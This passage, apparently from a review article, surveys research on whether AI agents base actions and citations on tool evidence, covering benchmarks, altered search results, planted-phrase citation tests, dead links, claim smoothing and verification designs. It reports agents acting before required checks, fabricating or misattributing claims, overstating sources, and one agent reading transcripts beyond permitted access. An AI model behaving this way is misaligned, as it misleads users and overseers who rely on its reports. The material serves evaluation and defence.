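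The benchmark scores the interactive cases with an Evidence Ledger, which records each fact the agent has established, the tool result it came from, and the person or item it describes. If R(a) is the set of facts that an action a requires, then:

a is supported if and only if every fact in R(a) is in the ledger before a.

Suppose an agent is about to refund charge C2 but has looked up only charge C1. Both are for $49.99, but the ledger doesn't count C1's amount as evidence about C2. It would also reject a page about the wrong Kestrel Point, even if the date matched. A program applies these rules, so the score doesn't depend on another model's output. Human reviewers checked 300 of the program's decisions about whether an action was supported and disagreed with five.

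The researchers tested five models, each with its usual harness and with a shared one, for a total of ten pairs. The table shows the results for the usual harnesses, as percentages. "Acted early" covers single-action runs in which the agent attempted an action, and gives the share in which it did so before finishing the required investigation. The last column gives the success rate when the agent finished investigating first.

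| Model and harness | Static judgement | Single action | Acted early | Success after investigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7 | 60.3 | 38.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5 | 52.7 | 45.8 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DSH | 96.5 | 61.1 | 38.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9 | 58.8 | 37.3 | 97.5 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7 | 32.1 | 66.9 | 97.7 |

Claude Opus 5 judged almost every proposed action correctly when given the evidence, but completed only 60.3% of the single-action cases in which it had to find the evidence first. With the shared harness, it scored 54.2% on those cases. When agents finished investigating before they acted, they almost always succeeded.

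The static and single-action columns come from different cases, so Lin and colleagues also ran a comparison on the same 100 cases. With the shared harness, DeepSeek scored 95% when it judged a supplied action and 52% when it had to investigate and act. GLM scored 97% and 28%.

An agent fails if it skips a required check, even if it then issues the right refund, so these gaps don't mean that agents took the wrong action in half of the cases. In another test, the researchers supplied a proposed action and asked the agent only to allow, block or defer it. Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code was right in 100% of cases when it received the evidence and 94.9% when it had to look for it. So the agents could often find enough evidence to judge a proposed action correctly, but they were much less reliable when they had to work out the action themselves and complete every check before taking it.

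Under a mandatory search rule, the early actions matter most. The interactive cases required about six specific lookups on average, so an agent could make several tool calls and still act without the decisive fact.

### Removing or replacing the evidence

Lin and colleagues caution that the ledger records observable support, not internal reliance. To test how much the evidence affects what agents do, they made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 single-action cases. They tested DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen with their usual harnesses, but not Claude or GPT.

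Withholding the record made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs without it. DeepSeek acted in both conditions in 22 of 42 cases, and only when the record was available in 19. By the counterfactual test, its action therefore relied on the record in a little under half of the cases. This estimate is rough because the comparison used only one run per case in each condition.

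In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, it had called the tool that normally supplies that record, so those 65 runs would have satisfied a rule requiring the call. The log doesn't show whether the agent asked for that exact record or noticed that it was missing. DeepSeek called the affected tool more than twice as often when the record was unavailable.

When the researchers changed a field in 22 of the cases so that the record ruled the action out, the agents' probability of acting fell by 55 to 70 percentage points. A warning that missing evidence doesn't make an action safe had no clear effect. Oddly, the agents became much more cautious when the requester said that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. DeepSeek then acted in 6 of the 43 cases, down from 23. The agents seem to have reacted to the conflict between this claim and what they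 could see, while a missing record alone was easier to overlook.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, asked 14 models 418 factual questions and rewrote the search results to contain a plausible false answer, such as naming the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current leader. The models gave the false answer 68.0% of the time overall, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. For instance, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they answered without searching, but several switched to Albert II when given the altered results.

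More capable models resisted false search results better, but not reliably. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave the false answer about half the time. They also gave it on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without a tool. Some models' written reasoning included doubts about the search result, or even the right answer, before they gave the user the false one. Telling the models to verify tool results made them repeat false answers less often, with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct.

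So search results can strongly affect answers, as a builder who requires a search would hope. But the more closely a model follows them, the more its accuracy depends on the source. The models were less likely to follow an implausible source. They adopted the false value 12.6% of the time when it was unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor.

Agents make less use of evidence they weren't looking for. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) studied agents in computing environments that contained a solution to the task. On one benchmark, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37% to 50% of cases. On another, they read in over 90% of attempts that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but used it in fewer than 7%. An agent might avoid such a shortcut because it resembles cheating, so these figures may exaggerate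 how much agents overlook. But a judge also comes across unexpected evidence, such as a note that a town has two lighthouses, and may ignore it.

### Calls that confirm and calls that repair

A tool call may change nothing, even if the agent reads the result carefully, because the agent already had the right answer. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied this with DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or measure them. In one example, an agent asked what a glove was made of wrote code that reloaded the picture unchanged, then answered correctly, as had a model without tools.

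The researchers reran each agent with tools forbidden and compared the two answers to each question where it had originally called a tool. The figures are percentages of those questions.

| Without the tool → with the tool | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 52.3 | 71.3 |
| Wrong → wrong | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| Wrong → right | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Right → wrong | 9.4 | 4.0 |

Most calls confirmed an answer the agent could have reached without them. Calls fixed about as many answers as they broke, and some changes in each direction will be due to chance. Thyme was an exception on mathematics and logic problems, where calls fixed about 27 of 123 answers and broke four.

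Guo and colleagues also trained a separate model without tools on similar data. That model, or DeepEyesV2 with tools forbidden, could solve 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%. These percentages are slightly inflated because each problem had two chances to be solved without tools.

They then tested the call and its result separately. When they kept the code the agent had written but replaced its output with an empty placeholder, DeepEyesV2 remained right or wrong on the same problems 83% to 94% of the time, depending on the type of task. When they kept the output and removed the call, that fell to 78% to 93%. DeepEyesV2's performance therefore depended at least as much on having written a call as on what the call returned. Thyme showed the opposite pattern, but by a small margin.

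Both agents are small, and the image already contained everything they needed. A web search can supply facts that weren't in a model's training data, so it can correct more wrong answers. For example, it greatly improved GPT-OSS-120B's results on short factual questions.

A search that only confirms what the judge already knew can still be useful to someone who has to trust the verdict. When the harbour trust's page agrees with a date the judge already knew, the search corrects no error, but it is still a real check if a different date on the page would have changed the verdict. Comparing the judge's results with and without tools can't show whether it would have.

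### When the tool computes the verdict

In one kind of task, a tool call can make the answer depend closely on its stated basis. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models that had to write an intermediate step before giving a final answer. In one task, a model graded chemistry answers by marking each item of a scoring guide true or false, then giving a total. In another, it checked a claim by answering several yes-or-no questions, then giving a verdict. The other two tasks used database queries and step-by-step traces of short programs.

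In all four tasks, a fixed rule C determines the correct final answer from the intermediate step. Write m for the model's intermediate step and y for its final answer. The researchers first measured how often the two agreed, meaning y = C(m). They then edited the intermediate step to m\*, asked the model for a new answer y\*, and measured how often the answers were consistent both times:

F_ID = share of cases with y = C(m)

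F_Strong = share of cases with y = C(m) and y\* = C(m\*)

If a model bases its answer on the checklist, it should change the answer when the checklist changes. The share of answers that match both the original and the edited checklist (F_Strong) should then be close to the share that match the original. On three of the four tasks, F_Strong was 18 to 23 points lower on average. For example, Qwen3-32B's fact-checking verdicts matched its own checklist 85% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited checklist only 50% of the time. The model seems to have often reached its verdict directly from the claim.

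The researchers then gave eight of the models a tool that applied the rule. Each model had to copy its checklist into a tool call, and the tool's output became the final answer. The gap fell below three points in most combinations of model and task, including for all eight models on fact-checking. The main exceptions were small models that had trouble writing a correct call. On the grading task, the gap was still 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B.

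Prompting Qwen3-8B to treat the checklist as the most reliable source raised its F_Strong on grading from 0.52 to 0.63 but lowered it on fact-checking from 0.31 to 0.21. Training the model to follow edited checklists raised its F_Strong on grading to 0.73 and left fact-checking almost unchanged.

The tool worked because it made the final decision instead of the model. In the earlier notation, ŷ = g(s_T), the tool replaces g with a fixed rule, so the model can depart from its checklist only by copying the checklist incorrectly. A search tool doesn't have this effect, because the model still has to interpret the text it returns.

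The approach therefore applies only where a builder can state the rule in advance. A judge of factual answers could record whether the page is about the right lighthouse, whether it gives the date of first lighting, and whether that date matches the answer. A few lines of code could then mark the answer correct only if all three are true. The model would still fill in the entries, possibly from memory without looking at the page. Somov and colleagues edited the checklists but not the evidence behind them, so their results don't show how often that happens. A builder could test for it by changing the date on the page and checking whether the last entry changes.

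## Whether citations support the claims they are attached to

Most people who read an agent's verdict never see its log, and can't rerun it with altered pages. They see its citations. Each citation raises four separate questions:

1. Does the link lead to a page that exists?
2. Is the page about the same subject as the claim?
3. Does the page support the claim?
4. Did the model rely on the page when it made the claim?

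By opening a cited page, a reader can check that it exists, is on the right subject and supports the claim, but not whether the model relied on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have answered from memory and then picked a document that agreed, and its output would look the same as if it had used the document to answer.

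They coined the term post-rationalisation for this behaviour. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. Some systems can't meet this definition because they write the answer first and then search for sources to attach. For other systems, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls faithfulness a "critical, unverified assumption".

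### Moving a citation with a few planted words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers. They asked it real users' questions, gave it five Wikipedia passages for each, and noted which phrases it cited to which passage. They then added one of those phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked again. A phrase with no facts around it is not a good reason to cite a document, so they took any citation of that document for the phrase as a sign of post-rationalisation.

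In the reruns where the phrase reappeared, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document the model had previously left uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

The experiment had no comparison runs without the planted phrase. A model may well cite a document again if it has already cited it for another fact, whether or not anyone alters it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with this control. Their model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence in its answer into a passage that it hadn't cited for that sentence, and measured:

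attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead, although the Ledger article was still in its context.

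When the passage was one that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited it somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the four words planted and 100% of the time without them. The high rate with the words planted therefore doesn't show that the words caused the citations. For passages the model hadn't cited, the control rate was zero. The control rates were exactly 100% and zero because removing the words restored the original prompt, and the model, which ran with randomness off, gave its original answer.

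The table shows the attributable rates for those uncited passages, as percentages of the cited sentences tested. The last three columns cover search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer was correct.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
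| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results for the original model as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits two of the three sets, but pooling all three gives 145 unfaithful citations out of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight.

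These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+. The new control can't explain the gap, because it was zero for this kind of passage. The two experiments used different models and prompts, and Command R+ attaches citations to short phrases rather than whole sentences.

Training for correct answers didn't make citations more faithful. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search scored 3.0 points lower than the original model. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. The agents also had to answer from fixed passages instead of running their own searches. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the reward doesn't depend on which passage the model cites.

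A moved citation doesn't always mean post-rationalisation. The altered passage contains some of the claim's words, so a model told to answer only from the passages might actually draw on it and cite it. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often this happened. The test is also better evidence of how a model chooses a citation than of where its answer came from. In the Joker example, the model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then attached the wrong number. Even when a citation doesn't move, the model may have answered from memory. Changing the fact in the cited page, as in the experiments in the previous section, tests reliance more directly.

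### Links that lead nowhere

Some citations can't be checked because their links don't lead to a readable page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems that had answered the same research questions. Two were deep research agents, which search many times and write a long report. The other eight were chat models with web search.

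When a link failed, the researchers looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page had existed but was gone, and as hallucinated if it had none. The table gives percentages of each system's links.

| System | Links | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
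| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

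Taken together, the deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links and the chat models 4.8%. Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links, accounts for the whole gap. OpenAI's agent hallucinated a smaller share of its links than six of the eight chat models did, so the gap reflects a problem with one product more than with deep research in general.

The archive is incomplete, so some links classed as hallucinated may once have worked. The systems are also old by late-2026 standards. In a second test with newer models and 168,021 links, Rao and colleagues found that 4.2% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were dead. In Claude's answers to healthcare questions, 17.4% of links were dead.

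Dead links are the easiest citation problem to fix, because a program can detect most of them without understanding the page. When the researchers gave these three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their answers to 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

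### Relevant pages that don't support the claim

A working link to a relevant page is a poor guide to whether the page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured all three properties separately. They had 14 models write cited reports on research questions, used a program to pair each sentence with its citations, and downloaded the cited pages. A judge model then decided whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for the 11 commercial models, as percentages:

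| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
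| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

The three open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Pixtral Large) produced a usable cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions, and the pages they cited supported 24% to 51% of claims. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

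The support figures are probably too low. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, the program applied it to every earlier uncited sentence, including any that the citation was not intended to cover. The relevance check used only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the support check had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence further down.

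Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls. With a limit of two, the cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of ten, the figures were 45.9% and 74.4%, and with 150 they were 16.7% and 57.9%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers think the models lose track of which fact came from which page. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed reports, whose claims are harder to support. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a rule that makes an agent search more often won't necessarily improve its citations.

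Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, audited products through their public websites, as an ordinary user would see them, with results as of 27 August 2025. They asked 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in various fields. They split each answer into statements and built two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation grid, Cᵢⱼ is 1 if statement i cites source j, and otherwise 0. In the support grid, Fᵢⱼ is 1 if source j supports statement i, according to a judge model. Two of their measures are:

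citation accuracy = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ / Σ Cᵢⱼ

citation thoroughness = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ / Σ Fᵢⱼ

Suppose an answer has seven citations, four of which point to a source that supports the statement. Its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. If the grid contains ten supporting pairs in all, its thoroughness is 4/10, because the answer cites only four of the ten. This table shows the percentages for citation accuracy:

| Provider | Ordinary search | Deep research |
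|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39.8 (GPT-4.5), 31.4 (GPT-5) | 79.1 (GPT-5) |
| You.com | 68.3 | 72.3, or 39.3 in its ARI mode |
| Microsoft (Bing and Copilot) | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Perplexity | 49.0 | 58.0 |
| Google (Gemini) | not tested | 50.3 |

Citation accuracy in deep research modes ranged from about 40% to 80%. (The paper's text gives 40.3% for Gemini, which doesn't match its table.) GPT-5 had both the highest and the lowest accuracy, depending on the mode, so readers can infer little about citation accuracy from the model's name unless they also know how the product searches.

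The judge's decisions about support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62 over 100 checks). The results for Perplexity's deep research mode are another reason for caution. The audit reports that 97.5% of the mode's relevant statements had no support in any listed source, yet 58% of its citations were accurate. Both figures can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

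### Claims that are stronger than their sources

Both audits treat support as a yes-or-no question, but a page can support part of a claim, or support it only under certain conditions. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied "smoothing", in which a conclusion has some support but goes further than the evidence allows. For example, a report on how a learning system can keep old knowledge while it learns new tasks concluded that the system should never permanently freeze the parts that store that knowledge, although the report's own sources included evidence that freezing works.

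To measure smoothing, the researchers extract a report's main conclusions and have two agents search all the documents the report cites. One agent looks for evidence that supports each conclusion, and the other looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading.

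On 65 research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. For two open research agents, QUEST and DR Tulu, the shares were 55% and 61%. A person who scored a sample of the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the true shares may well be lower. These are recent models, so the problem hasn't disappeared as models have improved.

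One cause is that agents cite pages they haven't opened. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying on search extracts for the rest. An extract often gives a study's main finding without its limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write their reports again, this time with the full text of the cited documents, with an instruction to match each claim to the strength of the evidence, or with both. The figures are the percentages of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

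| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29 | 61 |
| Instruction only | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents only | 23 | 51 |
| Both | 12 | 25 |

Giving the model the full text and asking it to report limitations worked much better together than either change alone. This makes sense because a model can't report a limitation it hasn't seen, and it may leave out one it has seen unless the prompt asks for it. A rule that requires only a search provides neither the full text nor the instruction.

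### How an early error spreads

In a long research run, an agent writes notes after each round of searching and uses them to plan the next. Suppose it takes the 1887 date on the foundation stone at Kestrel Point as the year the lighthouse opened, and records that in its notes. It then searches for the person in charge there in 1887, finds the master mason, and reports him as the first keeper. The cited page does name him as the man in charge that year, but the error came from a note that the reader never sees.

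Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, built DeepHalluBench, a test to find errors that deep research agents make during a run. They split each run into claims and planned actions, then checked the claims against the documents the agent had retrieved. A claim counted as fabricated if no retrieved document supported it. It counted as misattributed if the cited document didn't support it but another retrieved document did.

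| Agent | Fabricated claims (%) | Misattributed claims (%) | Actions built on an earlier false claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | not available |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0.9 |

These rates were measured on unusually difficult questions. The researchers chose 75 of the 100 because two other agents had made many errors on them, and altered the other 25 to make them unanswerable.

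Fewer than 2% of planned actions relied on an earlier false claim, so errors seldom affected the rest of a run. To find where chains of errors began, the researchers linked each error to any earlier one it seemed to depend on. They could do this only for the Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce agents, which show enough of their intermediate steps. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. On questions with a single correct answer, a fabricated claim in the agent's notes was often the earliest error that led to a wrong final answer.

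Part of this pattern would appear even if early errors were no more harmful than late ones, because an early error leaves more later steps that can repeat it. The researchers also linked two false claims if one implied the other. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, since both could come from the same misleading page.

However, they also found that the agents used less of the retrieved material as runs went on, even when the later documents were more relevant. This is another reason to worry about the early stages, because an agent that settles on an answer early may pass over the page that would correct it. Checking only the final citations would miss the false note about the lighthouse, but checking claims while the agent is still working could catch some such errors.

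### What a citation still gives the reader

In the experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), fewer than half of the participants who saw citations (42.1%) checked any of them. Those who checked more citations tended to trust the answers less. Some answers had random citations, and participants who checked these trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Some of the trust readers place in cited answers therefore seems to disappear when they check the citations.

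Checking every citation is often impractical. In *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5's deep research mode gave roughly 200 citations per answer (about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each). At 79% accuracy, about 40 of those would not support their statements. But a reader can learn a lot from a small sample. Checking five citations at random will turn up at least one unsound citation 97% of the time if half of the report's citations are unsound, and about two-thirds of the time if a fifth are.

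The main advantage of a cited claim over an uncited one is that it is easier to check. Someone who doubts an uncited claim has to find a source first, and if the search fails, they may not know whether the claim is false. With a citation, they can go straight to the page, and if it doesn't support the claim, they know that the agent's stated evidence is inadequate. The audits above also depended on citations, because they tested claims against the pages that the systems had named.

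Whether the model relied on a cited page matters little to a reader who checks that page. It matters more to a builder deciding whether to trust a judge's future verdicts, because sound citations don't show what the judge will do when its memory is wrong.

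## Checks that tie each claim to its evidence

Builders can have software compare the content of a turn with what the tools returned, instead of leaving that check to readers. Mandatory calling establishes only that the agent made a call. The table lists four designs, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What goes in | What it checks | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
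| Evidence labels | A report and the raw tool outputs | Whether a judge model finds support for each claim | The score follows from the labels | The judge model labels claims correctly |
| Provenance map | A recommendation and a map from its numbers to tool outputs | Whether every number has an entry | Every number has a recorded source | The tools are right, and the text describes the numbers properly |
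| GroundEval | An answer, a log and a list of required evidence | Whether the answer and the searches meet the requirements | The same log always gets the same score | The log and the list are complete |
| EG-VAR | A question, a table and rules for interpreting the table | A formal proof of the answer | The answer follows from recorded tool results and the rules | The table, the rules and the translation are right |

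### Labelling what the agent observed and what it inferred

Kamelhar separates observation from inference in outage reports by having a judge model split each report into single claims and give each claim two labels. The first is the type of evidence, such as a tool result, an alert, an inference or general knowledge. The second is whether the claim is grounded, ungrounded, contradicted or complementary. A complementary claim offers a further explanation without conflicting with the rest.

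The builder gives each type of evidence a weight between 0 and 1, with tool results near 1 and inferences lower. If W is the total weight of the claims in a group, the score is:

S = (W_grounded + W_complementary) / (W_grounded + W_complementary + W_ungrounded + ρ·W_contradicted)

The penalty for contradictions, ρ, was 0.5 in the reference setup. The system releases a report unchanged if it scores at least 0.80. It rewrites the report from the same evidence if the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, and investigates again if the score is below 0.65.

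Suppose tool readings weigh 1 and inferences 0.5. A report includes a reading that a processor's load passed 95%, which the tool output confirms. It also includes the inference that the load caused a slowdown, which no evidence supports. The report scores 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, so the system rewrites it. If the report also includes a memory reading that the tool output contradicts, the score falls to 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.50, and the system investigates again.

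The formula has two odd consequences. A contradicted claim never lowers the score more than an unsupported one of the same type, because ρ can't exceed 1. If the memory reading had been unsupported rather than contradicted, the score would have fallen further, to 0.40. A report made up entirely of inferences also scores a perfect 1 if the judge labels them all grounded, because the weights cancel.

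The labels are unreliable. Kamelhar tested the method on claims from FEVER, a public dataset of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. On 200 claims, GPT-5.4 labelled only 24% of the refuted ones as contradicted. With the same judge model, RAGAS, an older method that scores how much of an answer the evidence supports, flagged 63% of them. The comparison somewhat favours RAGAS, because any low score counts as catching a refuted claim, while Kamelhar's method gets no credit for labelling one ungrounded. The rates were also unstable, with Claude Opus 4.7 catching 6% of refuted claims in a run of 200 and 37% in a run of 1,000.

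A harder test used summaries that a model had deliberately written to overreach. Kamelhar had a separate model grade 50 of them for faithfulness. The correlation between its grades and the score was −0.24 (confidence interval −0.49 to 0.02), compared with 0.53 on single claims, so a high score did not indicate a faithful summary. One cause was that GPT-5.4 often labelled statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, which raised the scores of summaries that also contained fabrications. The grader was a language model, so human graders might have disagreed with it.

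In the runs on 200 such summaries, the whole process, including writing the summary, took about 10 to 40 seconds per summary, depending on the judge. The labels show an engineer which statements the judge classified as inferences, but they can't protect against a false tool output, which would receive the highest weight.

### Tracing each number to a tool output

Checking where a number came from needs much less judgement. The manufacturing system in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* applies its provenance map to recommendations for machining titanium rotor blades. A critic agent traces each number through the map, checks that every constraint taken from the technical literature cites a retrieved item, and checks that proposed corrections stay within safety limits. It then accepts the recommendation, sends it back for revision or escalates it to an engineer, which it must do if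 the recommendation still fails after a fixed number of revisions. An engineer can override the critic, and the system records the override.

One of the system's tools compares 16 blades made in sequence and estimates how the error at each point on the surface changes from one blade to the next. The predicted error on blade n is:

error = p + c + b·(n − 1)

Here p is the error expected from the machine's path, c is a constant remainder and b is the drift per blade. The system treats the drift as a sign that the cutting tool is wearing down. The map can show that b came from the calculation, but not that wear caused the drift. A machine that slowly warmed up might produce the same pattern. The map check alone would also pass a number that came from the right software tool but the wrong blade.

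The paper reports that its agents ran tools successfully up to 87.5 percentage points more often than a single model with the same tools. This figure measures tool use, so it doesn't show how many errors the map prevents.

### Checking that the agent looked before it answered

A provenance map is little help when an agent claims that something doesn't exist, because there may be no tool output to trace. GroundEval, Flynt's scorer, handles such claims by checking the steps the agent took as well as its answer. It records a normal run and drafts a contract, a machine-readable list of what the agent has to check, which documents it may use and what time period applies. A person corrects the draft, and a program scores later runs against it. The evidence ledger of Lin and colleagues applies a similar idea to actions.

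Flynt calls the test for absence "Silence". The program searches a company's event log for events that should have led to another event but didn't, such as a customer complaint with no written review afterwards. The contract then lists the places where the review would be. An agent that correctly answers that no review exists, but never looked in those places, loses most of its marks. The combined score is:

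S = (w_A·A + w_T·T)·(1 − v)²

A is the score for the answer, T is the score for the path, and v is the rate at which tool calls broke the rules on access or time. In the Silence test, w_A is 0.3 and w_T is 0.7.

The wrong answer about Jamie's wiki page therefore scored 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. Flynt reports that the agent had covered none of the required documents, so a path score of 0.273 doesn't mean it had checked 27% of the evidence.

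In another case, the agent had to determine whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. She couldn't, because the discussion was in meeting transcripts that her department had no permission to read. The agent opened four of these transcripts, noticed that Patty had once attended a meeting with both colleagues, and concluded that she had access. It scored 0 for the answer and 0.384 for the path, with seven access violations. The published combined score of 0.230 is the path score multiplied by its weight in this test (0.6 × 0.384), so it seems to omit the penalty for those violations.

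In the last case, the agent had to say whether a summary of contacts with outsiders would have existed if three employees hadn't first opened an incident. It found the incident ticket, which listed a chat thread connecting the two events, but didn't open the thread. It answered that the events were unrelated because they concerned different technical problems. Its path scored 0.637 and its answer 0.062. The agent should have opened the thread, but the correct answer came from the rules of a simulated company, which define what causes what. In a real company, the person who writes the contract would have to decide what causes what, and could get it wrong.

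Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions with and without tools. On the 39 Silence questions, its average answer score was 0.359 with tools and 0.487 without. On the 27 questions about causes, it was 0.063 with tools and 0.220 without. On the 30 questions about what a person could have known, the two scores were nearly equal. In these small samples from one model, there was no sign that access to the evidence improved its answers.

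A contract can also be incomplete. If the agent skipped a necessary check during the recorded run, the draft will omit it, and the reviewer has to notice that it's missing. This is manageable for company files, where someone can list the places to look, but nobody can list every page on the open web that might show the Kestrel Point lamp was lit in 1889. *EVIDENT* (2026) scores evidence paths in 220 tasks on real websites. It saves screenshots during each run, so anyone can review the score after the site has changed, but a judge model assigns the scores.

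### Letting only a proof checker mark a claim as verified

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, presents EG-VAR, which takes the final decision away from the language model. It uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Lean has a small core program, called the kernel, that checks every step of a proof. EG-VAR works as follows:

1. A model translates the question into a formal statement with a blank for the answer.
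2. A model requests queries on the source, which in Ren's tests is always a single table.
3. Ordinary software runs each query and records the query, the source and the result. This is an attested call. The software then writes the result into the proof file as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The model can't add axioms, so it can't invent a tool result.
4. The model fills in the blank and writes a proof from the recorded results.
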